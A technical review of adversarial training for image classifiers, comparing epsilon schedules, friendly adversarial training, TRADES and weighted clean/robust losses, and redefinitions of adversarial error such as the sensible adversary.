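A schedule helps much less for networks that train successfully without one. The table below compares a fixed ε with the linear schedule. Robust accuracy is measured under whichever of five attacks lowered it the most.

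| Data and network | Radius during training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, ε = 0.4 | fixed | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| | gradually raised | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ε = 8/255 | fixed | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| | gradually raised | 76.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, ε = 8/255 | fixed | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| | gradually raised | 81.5% | 44.3% |

The VGG network gained almost five points of natural accuracy, and its change in robust accuracy was within the variation between runs. ResNet18 gained a point and a half of robust accuracy but no natural accuracy.

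Liu and colleagues' full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, restarts the schedule twice during training and averages the three resulting networks. It brought ResNet18 to 49.3% robust accuracy, but most of that gain comes from combining networks, since combining three trained with a fixed ε reached 49.0%.

### Friendly adversarial training

Another remedy weakens the attack without changing ε. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that PGD is too strong when it keeps raising the loss of an image that the network already misclassifies. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The clean images formed two separate groups. After 20 full PGD steps, the groups were so thoroughly mixed that the remaining layers could hardly separate them. When the attack stopped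 at the first misclassification, the groups mixed much less.

Their method, friendly adversarial training, runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, allows τ more steps and then stops. An image that the network still classifies correctly gets the full number of steps. Setting τ to the maximum number of steps gives ordinary PGD training. A poor network misclassifies images after only one or two steps, so the attack starts weak and grows stronger as the network improves, without a planned schedule.

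In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training failed when the training radius exceeded about 0.06, twice the usual value. Friendly training kept its accuracy against PGD at larger radii, although with τ = 3 its accuracy also declined above 0.09. Both methods did badly above 0.075 against an attack that maximises a different loss, so part of friendly training's advantage at large radii may be specific to PGD.

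The following comparison with Mądry and colleagues' results uses a larger network. Robust accuracies are measured against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |

At the same training radius, friendly training gains two points of natural accuracy with no visible loss of robustness. Doubling the radius replaces that gain with one of about four points in robust accuracy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness need not compromise natural accuracy, but friendly training's 89.3% natural accuracy is still well below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training on a similar network.

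### A clean loss for part of the time

Both remedies use the clean loss without adding a term for it. The worst-case loss at ε = 0 is the clean loss, so a schedule that starts at ε = 0 begins with ordinary training. Friendly training with τ = 0 does something similar for individual images. If the network misclassifies a clean image, the attack stops before its first step and the network trains on the unperturbed image. Early in training, this happens with most images.

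Using the clean loss to start training is different from keeping it in the objective, so a schedule that begins with the clean loss is not a concession to the weighted sum. Once the schedule reaches its target, training minimises the robust loss alone, and the earlier epochs don't affect which classifier has the lowest loss. A permanent clean term does affect this, because it lowers the weight on boundary error relative to natural error. Friendly training falls between the two, because it keeps limiting the attack on misclassified images to the end unless τ rises.

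The difference matters most at radii where a constant classifier actually minimises the robust loss, as on the striped distribution. A schedule cannot help there, because it ends at an objective that the constant minimises. Mądry and colleagues intended the permitted perturbations to capture what looks similar to people, so a defender of their view can reply that a radius large enough to merge the classes is too large.

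### Random labels

Training on random labels separates capacity from optimisation more clearly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, so that a network could only memorise them. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES, which keeps a clean loss and penalises changes in the prediction under perturbation, did converge. The network evidently had enough capacity to memorise the labels robustly, but PGD training did not reach a solution that did so. Dong, Xu and colleagues link such failures to unstable gradients.

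The random-label experiment suggests that a clean term makes optimisation easier. Random labels offer no pattern that could help a network resist the attack, so the network must first memorise each image's label, and a clean loss gives it a steady signal for that. The experiment is weaker evidence that the clean term belongs in the objective. TRADES also differs from PGD training in that its penalty doesn't use the label, and either difference could explain the result. With the true labels, PGD training converges without a clean term on ordinary networks at the usual radius.

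### Attacks that are too weak

Weakening the attack too much can cause a failure very different from collapse to a constant. Much recent work replaces PGD with a single-step attack to save computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy against PGD can then fall to nearly 0% within a few epochs while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, a gap like the one Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet. Natural accuracy does not suffer, so a clean loss would not reveal this failure.

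A network trained on perturbations of one size can adapt to that size. One network, trained on perturbations of 8 brightness levels, remained accurate against one-step perturbations of 6 levels but did badly against perturbations of 2. A low loss at a few points is weak evidence of a low loss elsewhere in the ball of allowed perturbations, and the robust objective's guarantee requires a low loss throughout the ball. Friendly training avoids some of this risk because it stops searching for a perturbation early only once it has found one that the network misclassifies.

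Teymourian and colleagues address the problem by varying the step size. For each pixel, they draw it at random between 0 and a limit that adapts to the curvature of the loss. They still define adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues' objective, and they update the network on perturbed images only, with no clean term in the loss. The robust loss alone thus remained a normal starting point for research in 2026. However, they aim to reduce the computation that training requires, so their choice is poor evidence of which loss the most robust image networks use.

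## The case for a weighted sum of standard and robust losses

The robust loss penalizes a network equally for images it always misclassifies and images it misclassifies only under attack. That makes sense for a network under constant attack, but most networks see mainly ordinary inputs, and their owners may accept some vulnerability in return for fewer everyday mistakes. A weighted sum of a standard and a robust loss lets them adjust this trade-off. The first researchers to use such a sum wanted instead to improve accuracy both on ordinary data and under attack.

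### The early mixtures

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so if no pixel may change by more than ε, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The method then clips any pixels that fall outside the valid brightness range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. For a linear model with two classes, this step is exactly the worst perturbation. When such a model was trained to distinguish 3s and 7s, the step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

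The training objective of Goodfellow and colleagues averages the losses at the two points:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x′, y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives the standard and adversarial losses equal weight. This was the researchers' first guess, and because it worked well they did not try other weights. They wanted a regulariser, a technique that stops a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. On MNIST, a network with 1,600 units per layer had an error rate on unaltered images of 1.14% with ordinary training and an average of 0.78% with the combined loss. Keeping unaltered images in the loss is an obvious choice when the goal is fewer mistakes on such images. But the paper reports no run trained on altered images alone, so its results do not show that the standard loss was necessary.

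Kurakin and colleagues moved to ImageNet and gave the two kinds of image different weights. For a batch of m images, of which k are adversarial, their loss is

(sum of clean losses + λ × sum of adversarial losses) / (m − k + λk)

The denominator turns the sum into a weighted average. Each adversarial image replaces its clean original, so no batch contains both versions of an image.

They had two reasons for mixing standard and adversarial images. The first was that their network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch, and they found it important at this scale for each batch to contain both kinds of image. The second was natural accuracy. The table shows the results for different numbers of adversarial images in a batch of 32. The mixing weights are calculated on the assumption that λ stayed at 0.3, and the last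 column gives accuracy against one-step perturbations of 16 brightness levels.

| Adversarial images | Mixing weight α | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Raising the number of adversarial images from 16 to 32 lowers natural accuracy by 1.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, so the researchers chose 16. In the last row, the network trained with no clean images still had 76.3% natural accuracy. The clean loss therefore added a point or two, but the network did not need it to avoid collapsing into a constant classifier.

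The table gives little information about the right weight against a strong adversary, because multi-step attacks still defeated these networks. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step perturbations, but this added no robustness.

Adversarial training raised natural accuracy on MNIST but lowered it slightly on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset and hurts when the network cannot fit its training data, as is typical on ImageNet. If they are right, the loss on clean examples matters more on harder tasks, where adversarial training is more likely to reduce natural accuracy.

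### The bound behind TRADES

Zhang and colleagues gave the weighted sum a theoretical basis. They objected that the worst-case surrogate loss may be only a loose upper bound on robust error in complex problems, and that minimising it offers no way to trade robustness against accuracy. They therefore split robust error R into natural error N and boundary error B, found a surrogate for each part, and then weighted the parts.

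Their Theorem 3.1 applies to two classes. Let φ be the surrogate loss, so that an input with score f(x) and label y has loss φ(y·f(x)). Let S be the classifier's average surrogate loss, S\* the lowest possible value of S, and N\* the natural error of the Bayes classifier. The proof has four steps:

1. R − N\* = (N − N\*) + B. This is the decomposition of robust error with N\* subtracted from both sides.
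2. N − N\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(S − S\*). The function ψ comes from earlier work by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe and converts excess surrogate loss into excess natural error. It exists for any surrogate that is classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score.
3. B ≤ Pr[h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ in the ball]. The right-hand side is prediction change, which is never smaller than boundary error.
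4. Prediction change ≤ average of the maximum, over x′ in the ball, of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ). If the two labels differ, the product of the two scores is negative, and φ is then at least 1. If they agree, φ is at least 0.

Together, these steps give

R − N\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(S − S\*) + average of max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

The strength of the second step's guarantee depends on the surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an average loss within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees a natural error within 1 percentage point of the Bayes classifier's. For the exponential loss, φ(u) = exp(−u), ψ(θ) is 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same 0.01 gap guarantees only a natural error within about 14 points of the Bayes classifier's.

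The third step removes the true label from the robust term. The fourth step requires φ to be at least 1 for every negative number, which is true of the hinge loss and the other three losses that Zhang and colleagues list. Dividing a number by a positive λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ, and λ is not yet a weight at this step.

### How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case. For any value of R − N\* between 0 and 1, they construct a distribution and a classifier for which the two sides are almost equal. The distribution has two points, and at both the label +1 is at least as likely as −1. The classifier gives a negative score everywhere, so its prediction is constant. It has no boundary error, so the whole gap between R and N\* is natural error, and a small enough λ makes the penalty almost 0. The example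 proves that no tighter bound holds for all distributions, but it does not prove that the penalty is close to the boundary error of a useful classifier.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this second question by training a network to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, using the hinge loss at ε = 0.1, and computing both sides of the inequality for four values of λ. The right side was larger by 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points, which they describe as a very small difference. But the robust error was only 0.57% to 0.66%, so the bound was about twice the robust error. A factor of two is harmless on a task this easy, but on CIFAR-10, where robust error is around 50%, it would make the bound worthless as a guarantee, even if minimising the bound still produced a good network.

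### From the bound to an algorithm

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues train the network to minimise

average of [ L(f(x), y) + max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) / λ ]

Here f(x) is the network's predicted class probabilities for x, and L is cross-entropy. The first term is the standard loss. The second is large if the network's prediction for some x′ in the ball is very different from its prediction for x.

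This objective leaves out the bound's ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and moves λ outside the loss, where 1/λ becomes the boundary weight β. The theorem therefore supports the general form of TRADES, a standard loss plus a penalty on changes in the prediction. It doesn't show which β is best, so the user has to find a good value by experiment.

For each batch of images, the training algorithm proceeds as follows:

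1. Add a little random noise to every pixel of x to get a starting point x′.
2. Run K steps of PGD on x′ to raise L(f(x), f(x′)) instead of the loss against the true label.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower L(f(x), y) + β·L(f(x), f(x′)), averaged over the batch.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used K = 10 steps of 0.007 in a ball of radius 0.031, with 128 images in each batch.

Without the noise, the search would never leave x. The cross-entropy between f(x) and f(x′) is lowest when the two predictions are equal, so its gradient is zero at x′ = x. Ordinary PGD does not have this problem, because the loss against the true label usually has a non-zero gradient at x. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, is enough because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so its length does not depend on the gradient's size.

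The third step can lower the penalty by moving f(x′) towards f(x), moving f(x) towards f(x′), or making both predictions less confident. The last two changes can reduce natural accuracy, and the standard loss limits both.

### A penalty without the label

Because the penalty compares two predictions, a constant output can reduce it to 0. With cross-entropy this happens only if the constant is also confident. The cross-entropy between two predictions p and q is

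entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

where the entropy measures how uncertain p is, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far q is from p. A constant output has a KL divergence of 0 but still pays for its entropy, unless it gives one class a probability of 1. Implementations of TRADES commonly use the KL divergence alone. Every constant output then has a penalty of exactly 0, even one that assigns the same probability to all classes.

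In the KL version of TRADES, a constant classifier has zero penalty, so only the standard loss discourages it. With ten equally common classes, the best constant output has a total loss of about 2.30 at every β. Suppose another network has a standard loss of 0.5 and an average penalty of 0.2. Its total loss is 1.7 at β = 6, which is lower than the constant's, but 2.5 at β = 10, which is higher. Whether a constant minimises the objective depends on β and on how small a penalty an accurate network can achieve.

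The KL divergence also helps explain why TRADES produced a useful network at β = 6, although a constant classifier has a lower value of N + βB at that weight. Every change of label adds the full β under the 0/1 loss, while the KL penalty increases with the size of the change in probability. If an attack moves a two-class prediction from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, the label changes but the divergence is only 0.02. At β = 6, this adds 0.12 to the loss instead of 6. Many inputs can therefore lie near the network's decision boundary without adding much to the loss.

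In the early mixtures, by contrast, the robust term compares the prediction at x′ with the true label. A constant output has a loss of at least 2.30 in both terms, so the robust term already penalizes it.

The two kinds of robust term differ most on images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat" throughout the ball. A robust loss against the true label is 2.30, the same as the standard loss, and training on it pushes predictions throughout the ball towards "cat". The KL penalty is 0. If some perturbation raised "cat" to 60%, the penalty would be 0.55, even though the perturbation corrected the mistake. With the KL penalty, only the standard loss uses the label "cat", and only at x itself. As training corrects the prediction at x, the penalty pulls predictions in the rest of the ball towards it.

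The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so unlabelled images can help to estimate it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This is useful because labelled images are expensive, and a robust loss against the true label cannot use the plentiful unlabelled ones.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, uses both kinds of robust term. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, its objective is

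α × L(x′, y) + (1 − α) × L(x, y) + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ / λ

The first two terms are a mixture of the robust and standard losses. The third is the distance between the network's logits (the raw scores it later converts into probabilities) at the two points. A constant output reduces the third term to 0 but not the first two, which therefore penalize collapse.

Logit pairing differs from TRADES in how it chooses x′. It finds the point with the highest loss against the true label and then penalises the distance to that point, whereas TRADES finds the point where the penalty itself is largest. For an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently, the two searches will tend to find similar points. For the cat that the network misclassifies as a dog, logit pairing searches for a point that looks even less like a cat, so it would miss the perturbation that changes the prediction to "cat".

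The measure of distance also differs. If the scores for two classes change from 10 and 0 to 12 and 0, the distance between the logits is 2, but the probability of the first class, already above 99.99%, hardly changes. Logit pairing therefore penalises changes that have no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this distance has no theoretical guarantee, whereas theirs follows from the bound. The bound is loose, so this is a modest advantage, and their main comparison of defences does not include logit pairing.

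### Changing the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten values of β, six of which are in the table. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 at ε = 0.031, tested with a 20-step PGD attack. The MNIST network is smaller, with ε = 0.1 and a 40-step attack.

| β | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST natural | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
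| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the weight β works as its advocates intend. A user who cares mostly about ordinary images can choose a low β, and one who expects attacks can choose a high one. As β increases, the network loses more natural accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, it gains 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of natural accuracy. Between 1 and 5, it gains 6 points and loses 5, and from 4 to 5 it loses three times as much natural accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy.

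On MNIST, natural accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, while robust accuracy rises by four and a half points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near absence of a trade-off to MNIST being an easier task.

The CIFAR-10 figures do not fit the idea that training minimises N + βB. At β = 1 this sum is the robust error, so a classifier that minimises it has the lowest possible robust error, and raising β cannot help. In the experiment, however, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by six points. The network at β = 1 was therefore far from the minimum of robust error, and a weight above 1 made up some of the difference. The network may have missed the minimum because cross-entropy is a poor substitute for the 0/1 loss, because the optimisation stopped too early, or because what the network learned did not carry over to the test images.

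One can also check whether β matches the trade-off between natural and boundary errors in practice. If two classifiers minimise N + βB at weights β₁ < β₂, then going from the first to the second must add between β₁ and β₂ natural errors for each boundary error removed. Otherwise, one of the classifiers would be better at the other's weight. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 0.14 natural errors for each boundary error removed, which is within this range. Raising it from 4 to 5 added 0.75, when it should have added at least 4. At high values, raising β still removes boundary errors and adds natural ones, but β does not match the ratio between them.

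This weakens the argument that β lets users choose how much each kind of error matters. A user who considers a boundary error five times as bad as a natural error can't set β = 5 and expect the trained model to reflect that ratio. But it strengthens another argument for the weighted sum, because a user who only wants the highest robust accuracy still does better with β above 1, despite having no reason in principle to set it that high.

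### Comparisons with other losses

The next table compares TRADES with a mixture of standard and robust losses and with the robust loss alone on CIFAR-10, again at ε = 0.031 and under a 20-step PGD attack. The networks are wider than the ResNet-18 in the previous table. Zhang and colleagues implemented the mixture following Kurakin and colleagues, and the robust loss alone is Mądry and colleagues' method.

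| Training loss | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clean and adversarial losses | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Robust loss alone | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At β = 6, TRADES gains almost ten points of robust accuracy over the robust loss alone and loses 2.4 points of natural accuracy. At β = 1, it is better on both measures, though by smaller margins. The comparison at β = 1 is more informative about the loss function because, under the 0/1 loss, a boundary weight of 1 gives the same objective as the robust loss alone. The advantage at β = 1 must therefore come from the surrogate loss or other differences in training, not from weighting one kind of error more heavily.

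The mixture does worse than the robust loss alone on both measures, so adding a clean loss is not enough to improve natural accuracy. The success of TRADES is therefore not evidence that weighted sums work in general. But a single run at a single weight is only weak evidence against mixtures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that penalises changes in the prediction, as TRADES does, but picks x′ by adding random noise instead of searching for the worst point. It reached 94.64% natural accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. In high dimensions, random noise almost never points in a direction that fools the network, so a network can be stable under noise and still be fooled by adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that training with random noise on MNIST left an error rate of 86% to 90% on adversarial images.

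On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the choice of loss made almost no difference. The robust loss alone gave 99.36% natural and 96.01% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 99.48% and 96.07%.

TRADES also did well against attacks its inventors had not chosen. In a 2018 competition on small photographs in 200 classes, entrants submitted both defences and attacks, and the organisers scored each defence by how far the five best attacks had to change an image to fool it. A network trained with TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions, and attacks had to change images 11.41% more to fool it than to fool the runner-up. The entries differed in much more than their loss functions, so the result does not show that the TRADES loss was the reason it won.

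### Stronger attacks and newer losses

These accuracies date from 2019, and a better attack could lower them. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 reduced the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but a different kind of attack can reduce it more. Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020.

Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, trained a network to find unusual events, such as fights or accidents, in surveillance videos. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random abnormal frame a higher score than a random normal one. A network that gives every frame the same score has an AUROC of 50%. On one collection of crime videos, theirs had an AUROC of 78.7% under a 1,000-step PGD attack and 72.1% under AutoAttack. The drop may be larger or smaller for an image classifier,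 but testing with a long PGD attack can't replace testing with a varied one.

The problem Nafez and colleagues study seems well suited to a penalty that needs no labels, because each training video is labeled only "normal" or "abnormal" and nobody has marked which frames of an abnormal video show the event. They therefore start with a loss that compares the network's output on an altered frame with its output on the original. They liken this loss to the boundary term in TRADES and suggest adding it to the standard loss.

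The final method is closer to using the robust loss alone. A first network labels short chunks of the abnormal videos, and a second round of training minimises the worst-case loss against these labels, with no clean term. Using a network's own predictions as targets can go wrong. With these labels only, the AUROC within abnormal crime videos was 15.4% under attack, far worse than chance. Adding artificial anomalies at exactly known positions raised it to 53.4%. TRADES runs a similar risk wherever the prediction at x is wrong, although its standard loss keeps correcting predictions on the labelled images.

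Nafez and colleagues also saw near-collapse when they trained with correct labels for every frame of another dataset. AUROC on unaltered videos was 95.4% with training at ε = 0.5/255, but fell to 68.1% at 1/255 and 63.4% at 2/255. They did not test adding a clean loss. In a separate experiment with their generated labels, they raised ε gradually to 2/255, and the network reached 88.1% on unaltered videos. Although the two experiments used different labels, the contrast suggests that a gradual schedule can prevent such a drop here without a permanent clean term.

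Zhong (2025) challenges TRADES more directly in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis whose chapter on the subject is based on a 2023 paper with Mao and Mohri. The chapter studies a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Each loss adds up a contribution from every wrong class, then applies a function to the sum. A class's contribution grows as its score approaches or passes the true class's score. Cross-entropy uses a logarithm as the function, and other choices give less weight to images that the network gets badly wrong. For adversarial training, Zhong adds a term that makes the loss smooth.

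Zhong compared this loss with a strong 2020 version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Averaged over three runs, the new loss had higher natural and robust accuracy in every setting, including under AutoAttack. Changing the weight would normally raise one accuracy and lower the other, so a gain in both suggests a better loss function. The comparison doesn't show whether a clean term is needed, because the new loss also combines a robust part with an added term, and both differ from those in TRADES.

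## The case for redefining adversarial error

Whether or not a standard loss is added, training on the robust loss uses the usual definition of robust error, which requires the classifier to give the original input's label everywhere in the ball around that input. If an adversary turns a picture of a 3 into one that everybody reads as an 8, the classifier must still answer 3. Suggala and colleagues consider this a flaw in the definition. People classify images accurately and are rarely fooled by small changes, so a result that no classifier can be both accurate and robust seemed to them to depend on the wrong measure of robustness. They count a perturbation only if it leaves the right answer unchanged.

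### A reference classifier

The new definition needs a judge of the right answer, the reference classifier g. For images, g is human vision. A perturbation δ of size at most ε is adversarial for a classifier h if

h(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and h(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

The adversarial risk A is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. An input on which h and g already disagree does not count, because Suggala and colleagues treat that as an ordinary error. Training minimises

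N + λA

where N is the natural error, still measured against the labels in the data, and λ ≥ 0. If we dropped the requirement g(x + δ) = g(x) and used the label y in place of g(x), A would be the boundary error B and λ the boundary weight β.

A constant classifier still has an adversarial risk of 0 because its label never changes. A classifier that contradicts g on every input also has an adversarial risk of 0, so the standard term is still necessary. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) instead avoids the problem by counting an input as robust only if the classifier is correct on it as well as consistent. It rejects consistency alone because a constant classifier is completely consistent.

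### Why the weight no longer matters

Theorem 1 of Suggala and colleagues assumes that g is a Bayes classifier. Under the 0/1 loss, every minimiser of N + λA is then also a Bayes classifier, for any value of λ. This is because g has the lowest possible natural error and an adversarial risk of 0, since it cannot disagree with itself. So g minimises both terms, and any classifier with a higher natural error has a higher total.

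On the striped distribution, attacks on the Bayes classifier no longer count as errors under the new definition, because they all change the true label. The Bayes classifier's total loss is therefore 0 at every λ, while a constant classifier's is 1/2. Under the usual definition, constant classifiers did better at every β above 1/2.

If there is only one Bayes classifier, ordinary training is enough to find it, and Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is unnecessary in that case. But Bayes classifiers can differ wherever the data have probability zero, and the adversarial term helps choose between them there.

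The theorem also covers the logistic loss, provided that the more likely label's probability always exceeds 1/2 by more than some fixed amount.

### The margin condition

The usual definition gives the same result if a Bayes classifier keeps its distance from the data. The margin condition requires some Bayes classifier η to satisfy

Pr[η(x′) ≠ η(x) for some x′ in the ball around x] = 0

This η has the lowest natural error and no boundary error, so it minimises N + βB at every β. Any other minimiser must have the same natural error, so it is also a Bayes classifier. This is the part of Theorem 3 that covers 0/1 loss. At β = 1 the objective is the plain robust error, so under the margin condition, training on the robust loss alone has a Bayes classifier as its optimum. The condition applies to predictions, so labels can still be noisy.

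Theorem 4 covers the case where no Bayes classifier meets the condition. Let p be the smallest share of inputs, over all Bayes classifiers, at which the prediction changes within the ball. A Bayes classifier is right on at least half of these inputs, so its boundary error is at least p/2 and its total is at least βp/2. A constant classifier's total is at most 1. If p is positive, the constant classifier has a lower total than every Bayes classifier once β exceeds 2/p.

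Two squares of side 2 illustrate the condition, one covering horizontal positions from −3 to −1 and the other from 1 to 3. Inputs are equally likely to fall in either square. The label is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, except that 30% of labels are wrong. A classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at horizontal position 0 is a Bayes classifier with a natural error of 0.3. In the ℓ∞ norm, the margin condition holds up to ε = 1.

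For ε between 1 and 3, a share (ε − 1)/2 of the inputs lies within ε of the threshold, and the classifier is right on 70% of them. Its total is therefore

0.3 + 0.35β(ε − 1)

A constant classifier's total is 0.5. The table compares them at β = λ = 1 and also gives the total under the new definition, with the threshold at 0 as the reference.

| ε | Threshold at 0, usual definition | Threshold at 0, new definition | Constant, either definition |
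|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.388 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1.75 | 0.563 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

Under the usual definition, the constant classifier has the lower robust error of the two once ε exceeds about 1.57. Pairing conflicting inputs shows that no other classifier has a lower robust error than the better of these two, so the constant is a minimiser above that threshold. The general bound in Theorem 4 is loose here. At ε = 1.5, p is 1/4, so the theorem guarantees that the constant is better only above β = 8, but the formula shows that it is better above β = 1.14.

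In the squares example, the new adversarial term also favors some Bayes classifiers over others. Any threshold between −1 and 1 gives a Bayes classifier, so minimizing standard error alone does not distinguish among them. Suppose the reference switches at 0, ε is 0.5 and a classifier switches at 0.9. The adversary can push inputs between 1 and 1.4 below 0.9 without crossing 0, so 10% of all inputs are vulnerable and the total is 0.3 + 0.1λ. Any threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 0.3.

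Suggala and colleagues tested the condition on a similar pair of squares, set 0.4 apart, with three quarters of the data in the right square and no wrong labels. They drew 100,000 training inputs and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units against PGD. The network's natural error was 0 up to ε = 0.2, as Theorem 3 predicts. The margin condition fails beyond that radius, but at β = 1 a classifier can still minimise robust error without losing accuracy up to ε = 0.4, by moving its threshold within the gap, away from the more common class.

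### The missing reference

The main objection to the new definition is that nobody can compute g during training, because the Bayes classifier is what training is supposed to find. A person can judge individual images, and Suggala and colleagues suggest consulting one during the search for perturbations, but they acknowledge the cost and leave the algorithm to future work. With seven attack steps for each of 50,000 training images, the person would have to judge 350,000 images in a single pass through the data.

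Their image experiments therefore minimise the usual objective, N + βB with a surrogate loss. For a network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.05, raising β from 0 to 1 lowered natural error from 10.1% to 8.5% and boundary error from 66.8% to 16.9%. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.01, the same change raised natural error from 57.1% to 59.1%, although β = 0.01 lowered it to 53.9%. According to the paper, a weight above about 5 can severely hurt accuracy. These results show that a moderate adversarial term can act as a regulariser on small datasets, but they do not test the new definition.

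Human vision may also differ from the Bayes classifier. The trade-off then returns, because the standard term favours the Bayes classifier while the adversarial term favours agreement with people, and the result again depends on λ.

### The sensible adversary

Kim and Wang build on the same idea but combine both terms into one loss. Their sensible adversary leaves x unchanged if the Bayes classifier misclassifies it. Otherwise, it chooses the point with the highest loss among those in the ball that the Bayes classifier assigns to the true label y. The sensible robust risk is the average loss at the chosen points.

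Under the 0/1 loss, a classifier's sensible risk is never below its natural error, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged. The two are equal for the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, so it also minimises the sensible risk. A constant classifier's stability doesn't lower its sensible risk below its natural error, so no separate standard loss is necessary.

Redefining adversarial error sacrifices some robustness near the boundary between classes. In Kim and Wang's example, the inputs fill a unit square, with one class in the left half and a more common class, with share p, in the right half. The Bayes classifier switches at 0.5. For ε below 1/4, the classifier with the lowest ordinary robust error switches at 0.5 − ε, because mistakes on the rarer class add less to the total error. With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, this shift raises natural error from 0 to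 5% and lowers robust error from 20% to 10%. Minimizing the sensible risk instead keeps the switch at 0.5. Kim and Wang call the remaining weakness "reasonable gullibility", which is a fair description if the perturbation has changed the class.

They also argue that the sensible adversary can improve natural accuracy when the training data leave gaps. Suppose the training inputs cover only nine small squares, which make up a quarter of the unit square. A classifier can be right on all of them and wrong everywhere else, giving a natural error of 75% over the whole square. Training against the sensible adversary extends the correct labels by ε around each small square, without crossing the Bayes boundary. At ε = 1/12 the extended squares cover the whole unit square, so even the worst minimiser has no natural error.

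Kim and Wang's training algorithm uses the network itself in place of the Bayes classifier. It runs PGD on an image as long as the network assigns the true label a probability of at least c, a number between 0.5 and 1. If a step lowers the probability below c, the algorithm undoes that step and stops. It leaves misclassified images unperturbed. In the exact version of this training loss, each image falls into one of three cases, shown here for c = 0.7.

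| Probability of the true label at x | At the worst point in the ball | Standard loss | Robust loss | Sensible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

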